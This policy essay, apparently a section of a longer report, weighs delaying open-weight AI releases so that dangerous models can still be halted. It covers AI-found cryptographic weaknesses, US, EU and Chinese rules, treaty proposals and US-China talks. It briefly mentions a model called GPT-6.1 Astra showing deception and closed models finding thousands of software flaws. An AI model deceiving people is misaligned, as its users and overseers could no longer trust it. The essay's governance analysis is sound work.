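
On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers as well.

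The companies had told the US government first. They are keeping their methods secret. They also moved up their own switch to the newer standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

This allows a comparison between a real preparation time and the lag of open-weight models. If the companies finish on June 30, 2027, they will have taken almost seven months from the announcement. Suppose a closed model with the same ability had launched on the day of the announcement, and an open-weight model had matched it three months later. Anyone could have downloaded the open-weight model from about March 5, nearly four months before the switch was complete.

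In fact the models were unreleased, which gives the companies more time. If the companies would ordinarily have launched them on April 1, 2027, a three-month lag would mean open-weight equivalents arrived around July 1, just after the deadline. The result also depends on the lag. If it is four to seven months, AISI's range for hacking, the open-weight equivalent of a model launched on December 5 would arrive between early April and early July.

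The companies have not published the dates of the discoveries, so nobody outside them can say which case is closest. Holding back a launch prevents other developers from distilling the model, but they can still make progress on their own. An open-weight model may also match a closed one on general tests but be worse at breaking cryptography, much as Kimi K3 fell short at hacking.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also unusually well equipped to move fast. AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives the start of 2031 as US and British authorities' target for the switch. If an organisation needs four years on average and attackers need three months, Commey's formula gives the organisation about a 6 percent chance of finishing first, however long the window is. The real chance is probably lower, since a planned four-year project rarely finishes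 in its first few months.

The defenders had a big advantage in this case because replacement methods already existed. On December 2, eight large technology companies had used Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) to back the US government's call for a faster switch to them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing the old ones.

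Testing can also find a weakness in a method before anyone depends on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack affected no system in use, so nobody had to replace anything urgently.

A three-month delay would let a few well-prepared companies protect their most important systems against a danger like the one announced in December. It would not give the rest of the internet time to switch. But while the weights are private, the companies holding them can add safeguards against using the models to attack cryptography, which they say they are doing.

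### The demand for stronger evidence

The AI Frontiers guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes the best-argued case against delaying open-weight models. It objects to an emerging consensus among American companies that open-weight models should stay behind the best closed ones. The essay argues that a risk estimate deserves weight only in proportion to the confidence behind it, and that society does not restrict speech, electricity or the web without specific evidence of harm. It cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control over AI and that AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders was unclear.

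The essay also points out that others besides developers can provide protection. Banks can block criminal payments, security companies can repair software, and suppliers can control the materials for weapons. If those protections work, keeping the weights private adds less safety than it seems to.

Part of this argument is now out of date. In August 2025, the essay described the advantage that the best models gave criminals as negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. This is specific evidence of a dangerous ability, but only for hacking.

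A temporary delay is also one way to get the evidence the essay calls for, because testers and users can find out what a hosted model does. The developer loses some months if the fears are wrong, but the essay itself acknowledges that open models may be impossible to withdraw if the fears turn out to be justified.

A supporter of the essay could reply that the delay never ends for people who rely on open weights, because by the time each model comes out, there is a newer one they cannot have. Suppose a developer is four months behind the best closed models and has to wait another six before publishing. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, then on the day the open-weight model comes out, closed models will handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as it can. Without the delay, they would handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

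This is a serious drawback, but this developer's wait would fall to two months if the six months started when the first equally capable closed model launched.

The essay's own alternative would also take some time. The essay would accept a requirement that developers get outside evaluations before release, share them with government institutes, and explain in writing their decision to publish. A developer that waited for a study like Concordia AI's, which came out 104 days after DeepSeek's model, would be delaying the release of its weights even without a rule about delay.

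### Cost, competition and control

Most people who want open weights want them for ordinary uses. A hospital with its own copy of a model, for example, can analyse patient records without sending them to another company. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) that open models promote competition through local control and lower costs, and calls for the United States to invest in more of them.

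AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent an essential technology from a few companies. By August 2025, by its count, developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar point about ownership, that a hosted model always remains subject to the provider's rules.

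A delay preserves most of these benefits but postpones them. Models that are already public continue to limit what closed developers can charge for routine work. Competition suffers mainly for the newest model, which only the developer and its chosen partners can sell during the wait. A developer could reduce this problem by letting several cloud companies host the model, but this would also give more people a chance to leak the weights.

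Financial incentives can make a developer a poor judge of how long to delay its own release. Commey points out that a developer profits from controlled access whether or not the delay improves security, so it may restrict a model for longer than is good for society. A developer can also publish too readily if publication undercuts a competitor and strangers are the ones harmed by misuse.

The two sides of this dispute agree on more than their arguments suggest. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks" and leave the developer's control once released. Anthropic, which sells closed models, says it has never advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The two sides disagree mostly about which models are dangerous enough to hold back and who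 should decide.

### National dependence

Countries without leading AI companies have another reason to want weights they can keep. The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off every foreign customer within hours. The government later reversed it, but according to Lawfare, the lost trust will be hard to repair. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

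This objection applies to the emergency halt itself, because a government that can stop a dangerous model everywhere can also cut off another country's hospitals and ministries, perhaps during a trade dispute. Those customers cannot know in advance that the government will use this power only in emergencies.

Many national projects already depend on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from existing open weights and another 4 combine this with building from scratch.

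That supply may not last. China announced draft export controls in October 2026. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what they would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. The Straits Times commentary *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was not cutting off its models but was making clear that it could. It also warned that a cutoff could be devastating for start-ups and research institutions abroad.

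Open weights protect a country from losing the models it has already downloaded, but they don't guarantee access to the next version, and they can create a new dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models with Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms, because Chinese companies can give away the weights and sell the services around them. The Centre for Future Generations similarly warns Europe that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

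A fixed delay is easier on these countries than a permanent restriction, since they would still receive each model and could never lose it afterward. A national project that spends a year adapting a model will be using an old one in any case. The delay does more harm if only some developers observe it. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who expected that after the June order much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models to American closed ones, at least on the margin. If American developers waited while Chinese ones published, they would probably lose users and still fail to keep the capability haltable.

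### The loss to safety research

Researchers who have a model's weights can do work that a hosted service does not normally allow. They can study its internal activity, fine-tune it to see whether its safety training survives, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Özcan and colleagues list research among the main benefits of open-weight models. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, the expertise to understand AI may end up in a few companies.

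Researchers can do some of this work on older models. For example, they can use a model from last year to develop a new method for detecting deception. The newest models matter more for testing whether the method still works on them, or whether they have faults that earlier models lacked.

A developer can answer much of this objection by giving outside researchers the weights, or a secure place to work with them, before the public release. OpenAI gave four institutions early access to GPT-2 in this way. But someone has to choose the researchers, and a developer may prefer those who are unlikely to embarrass it. An unknown student with an unusual idea will probably not be chosen, and selective access is not a good substitute for letting anyone study the model.

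Shutting out researchers also makes a halt less likely to succeed, because faults take longer to find. If UK AISI had received Kimi K3's weights on the day the hosted service launched, it would have had eleven days to test them while Moonshot could still cancel the release.

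## What laws and international agreements could add

During those eleven days, UK AISI and CAISI could report what they found, but only Moonshot could have cancelled the publication of Kimi K3's weights.

Unlike a company's promise, a law or international agreement could bind every developer able to release a model with a given capability, including those that would rather not wait, and could give someone outside the company the power to stop a scheduled release. Both are necessary because a halt would no longer be possible if a rival released such a model or if nobody could stop a scheduled release.

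### The American record up to 2025

In 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the federal government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. The agency had too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones.

Under the NTIA's plan, officials would list specific risks and choose an early indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses for each. Closed models would provide much of the early warning, during the time open models take to match them. The NTIA calls this lag the "policymaking runway". The NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models developers should test before publishing the weights. If a risk crossed its threshold, one option was to let the public use such models only as hosted services, which would keep a halt possible.

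This plan is weak because it relies on the government acting within the runway. The NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. The runway also seems to have shortened. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed models, depending on the task, but the gap is 2 to 7 months in most of the recent measurements. Congress rarely passes a law in that time, so officials would already need the legal power to act when the warning came.

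California's legislature tried to create such powers in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Developers of open-weight models had objected to an early version because they could not switch off copies on other people's machines. Legislators narrowed the duty, and in the final text a full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and its modified versions only where the developer controlled them.

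A developer that had published its weights could therefore have complied by switching off its own servers while every downloaded copy kept running. Another clause did restrict publication, barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. This worked like a fixed threshold. The developer made the first judgement, and the state's attorney general could sue if that judgement was wrong.

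Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and might miss dangerous smaller ones. The NTIA had raised a similar problem with a federal definition that referred to "tens of billions of parameters". Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet that definition but beat the older Llama 2 70B, which met it, on a number of benchmarks. California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

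In January 2025 the Biden administration announced licence requirements for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed ones trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in some countries, but not to publish them. The Commerce Department's reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration began withdrawing the rule in May 2025.

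### What Washington decided in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House). It set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. A model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

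In July, OpenAI and Anthropic favoured closer scrutiny of open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The industry letter supporting open weights, which Microsoft (2026) also published, opposed a ban.

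On August 4, officials showed AI companies the framework for the review. It covered only closed-source models, which excluded open-weight ones, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. At the same meeting, officials said they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models once they reached frontier-level capability.

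The White House still had not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it had made that change. On the wider debate, Mozilla writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Washington left publication of weights unrestricted and kept the review voluntary, so even if the review now covers open-weight models, a developer can skip it. The order also gives reviewers no power to stop a release.

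MacCarthy considers the review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls. That pressure is real for American companies that have seen what happened to Claude Fable 5, but much weaker for Chinese developers. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

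There is a reasonable case for treating open-weight models differently. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that the summer's break-ins came from closed models, so the companies that control those models should contain them better. It opposes turning Washington into a "national software-release office". But closed developers' control over their models is also a reason to review open models more strictly before release, because nobody can correct a mistake in an open model afterwards.

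### Export orders and free speech

In June, the Commerce Department used existing US law to restrict two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sent the company a letter requiring a licence for them, a procedure that normally applies to exports of goods, software and technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a question to its model and gets an answer.

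Publishing weights looks much more like an export, since the file leaves the country. The NTIA thought the government might be able to restrict publication under existing export law, though the agency did not examine the legal question in detail. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

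An order to keep weights private would also face a constitutional challenge. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that courts have treated computer code as protected speech, which makes it hard for the government to forbid publication in advance. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, since they are numbers a computer learned rather than something a person wrote, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

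Those protections could conflict with a cautious threshold. American courts that have let officials license speech in advance have usually required a quick decision, prompt judicial review, and proof from the government that it may forbid publication. A rule designed to keep a halt possible would instead keep weights private whenever tests were inconclusive. A court might accept a short, renewable hold more readily than an indefinite one, especially if the government had to name the danger it was investigating.

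### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a binding rule. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they plan to publish the weights.

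The EU AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the weights have already been published, a recall could remove the official download page but could not retrieve copies people have downloaded.

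A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can comply with the Act. Signatories agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they set in advance. Özcan and colleagues note that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. Mistral, the leading European developer of open-weight models, committed to the code. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to follow the Act.

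The code also requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. As with DeepSeek's tiers, each stronger open release can therefore lower the protection the code requires for weaker models.

European law gives an outside authority some power to stop a release, which American federal law does not clearly do. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the training threshold, so the Commission can learn about the model early. But signatories to the EU code of practice only have to submit their full risk report around the time of release. If a developer publishes a model's weights on launch day, the Commission may receive the report too late to act on it. Requiring the report a few months before the weights are published would fix this without changing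 the tests.

### What Chinese rules cover

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China. Özcan and colleagues say it applies to both open and closed models but focuses more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. Companies must register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment. It is unclear whether a company that only publishes weights for download is offering a service to the public.

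The AI Safety Governance Framework, an official but voluntary document, addresses openness more directly. Its second version, from September 2025, warns that a flaw in an open-source base model can spread to the products built on it. It does not set a capability level above which developers must keep weights private. The three tiers DeepSeek adopted in December 2026 are company policy, so DeepSeek can change them.

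The draft export controls that China announced in October 2026 may matter more for a halt. If the final version covers model weights, Beijing would have a legal way to stop a Chinese company from publishing them abroad. Its motive might be to protect Chinese technology rather than to prevent accidents, but it could use the same power to stop a dangerous release.

### Mandatory review and the safe harbour

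Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that every frontier model be independently evaluated before its release in the United States. Whether a model needs an evaluation would depend on its amount of training and its capabilities, and evaluators would have to determine whether it is safe to release. The requirement would bind foreign developers that want American customers, but the proposal would still need to give someone authority to act on a finding that a model is unsafe.

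The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block a release. A developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline, so the plan would ensure review before release only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. A missed deadline may be tolerable for a hosted model, because the evaluation can continue after launch, but a developer releasing weights should have to wait until the evaluation is finished.

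The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust protection that leading American developers want so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. Any company that claimed this protection, called a safe harbour, would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The natural penalty for breaking this commitment would be losing the protection.

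The evaluation could keep an emergency halt possible if a failed or unfinished test postponed publication. But the proposal is mainly meant to get more weights published, so that developers who now build on Chinese models have American alternatives. A predictable schedule also creates the pressure seen with Kimi K3, so the evaluator would need clear authority to postpone a release.

The safe harbour itself could help in an emergency that involves several companies. To stop a dangerous capability, rivals must share what they know and agree to act together, and competition law makes their lawyers nervous about both. Just Security reports that company lawyers cannot confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Removing that obstacle would let companies decide faster, even if Congress rejected the part of the bargain about open weights.

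### A treaty limit

A treaty could set a fixed threshold for every country that joined. The narrowest version would bar developers from publishing the weights of models above an agreed level of dangerous capability, but would still let them train and host those models. Each government could then still switch off the ones hosted on its territory.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, wants to go much further. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would track AI chips and gather all but the smallest clusters in facilities that inspectors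 could check. No new models would be trained above the limit, so there would be no weights from such models to publish.

The limit is lower than what developers have already used for models that anyone can download. A common estimate of training effort multiplies six by the number of parameters active at a time and the number of tokens in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, that gives:

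6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Copies of V3 would survive the treaty. The ban on large training runs would stop new models from becoming much more capable, and control of the chips would let governments interrupt large-scale use of the old ones. MIRI's researchers believe the treaty would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they warn that better training methods could weaken it by letting developers reach the same ability with less computation. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

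Violations of the narrow treaty would be easier to detect, because publication is visible to everyone and no inspector would have to enter a data centre. But publication is irreversible, so governments would have to stop a release while it was still being planned. That would require advance notice of models near the threshold or good intelligence about foreign companies.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states will deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Sabotage is a poor way to enforce rules on open-weight release. It might delay a foreign model before its developer published it, but it would not affect copies that were already public, and it could start a war.

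### A developer outside the rule

Under most of these proposals, a developer in a country outside the rule could still release open weights and end the period in which an emergency halt is possible. Lawfare reports that on June 13, the day after the US government's order against Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it. No American order could have stopped that release, though GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5 and so did not replace everything the order against Fable 5 had removed.

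The constant-rate model used earlier for rival releases gives a sense of how much coverage matters. In that example, rivals published at a rate of 3.0 a year, and theft and leaks added 0.3. Suppose Chinese companies are responsible for seven-eighths of the rival releases and American companies for the rest. (By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. That measures use, not who publishes a capability first, so the split is only illustrative.) If every developer under the rule obeys it and the others do not speed up, the chances are:

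| Developers the rule binds | Remaining yearly rate | Chance the window is open after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 19% |
| American only | 2.925 | 23% |
| Chinese only | 0.675 | 71% |
| American and Chinese | 0.3 | 86% |
| American and Chinese, but a third country's developer publishes once every two years on average | 0.8 | 67% |

An American rule alone adds four percentage points. The EU's rule could in principle do more, since it covers Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. However, a company could choose not to offer its model there and publish the weights elsewhere, and Europeans could still download them.

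The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour also fails the test, because a Chinese developer has no reason to seek protection from American antitrust law. MIRI's treaty would meet the test if both China and the United States joined and the coalition controlled enough of the world's chips to prevent a non-member from training a comparable model. A narrow ban on publication would be more vulnerable, since a single capable developer not bound by the ban could undermine it.

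### How far one country's rule can reach

MacCarthy points out that US law reaches Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which is the best reply to the claim that national rules are useless. MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety assessment and compares the ban with gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75 percent of the world's computing capacity, so an order to American hosts could greatly reduce a large model's use.

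This is a good argument for such a law, but it supports a weaker goal than a halt. Stopping three-quarters of the use may be very worthwhile if the danger is a moderate increase in crime, but it isn't enough if one group with a single copy could start a pandemic. Just Security also expects export controls on open models to be porous and to reduce American influence.

A national rule works much better when the danger is a fault in one company's model, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's deception. An American law that let officials postpone an American company's release of a model would keep it possible to halt that model without China's help.

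The rule could reach further if the United States made compliance with its safety requirements a condition for selling any model there, open or closed, as MacCarthy suggests. Moonshot earns money from its hosted service, so losing American customers could hurt it. The condition would put less pressure on a developer that had few American customers or published its weights for prestige.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

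The strongest reply is that very few countries would have to agree. The United States and China are home to nearly all the developers close to the frontier, and in the illustration above, binding both raised the chance of a six-month window from 19 to 86 percent. Both governments also have their own reasons to want a halt, since a downloadable model that can attack hospitals or help make a pathogen threatens Chinese cities as much as American ones.

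Hedlin argues that an agreement would be easier if both the US and China had leading open-weight models, because otherwise a US proposal to restrict them would look like an attempt to cripple China's AI industry. Hedlin wants the US government to promise to pay developers for open-weight models that meet performance and safety standards, and to share methods for making such models safer, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This might make a deal fairer, but it would also increase the number of companies that could make an emergency halt impossible by releasing a model before any deal existed.

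Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24, 2026. Afterwards the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither account includes a limit on publishing weights.

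The Chinese wording at least gives negotiators a place to start, because a downloaded model is hard to keep under human control if that means being able to switch it off. MacCarthy thinks cooperation can last if the shared interest is clear, narrow and technical, and notes that the two countries already work together against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. The incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. If American testers found a serious danger in a hosted Chinese model during a wait like Kimi K3's, they could warn Beijing while the weights were still private. Someone in Beijing would need the authority to postpone the release and would have to decide within days for the warning to stop it.
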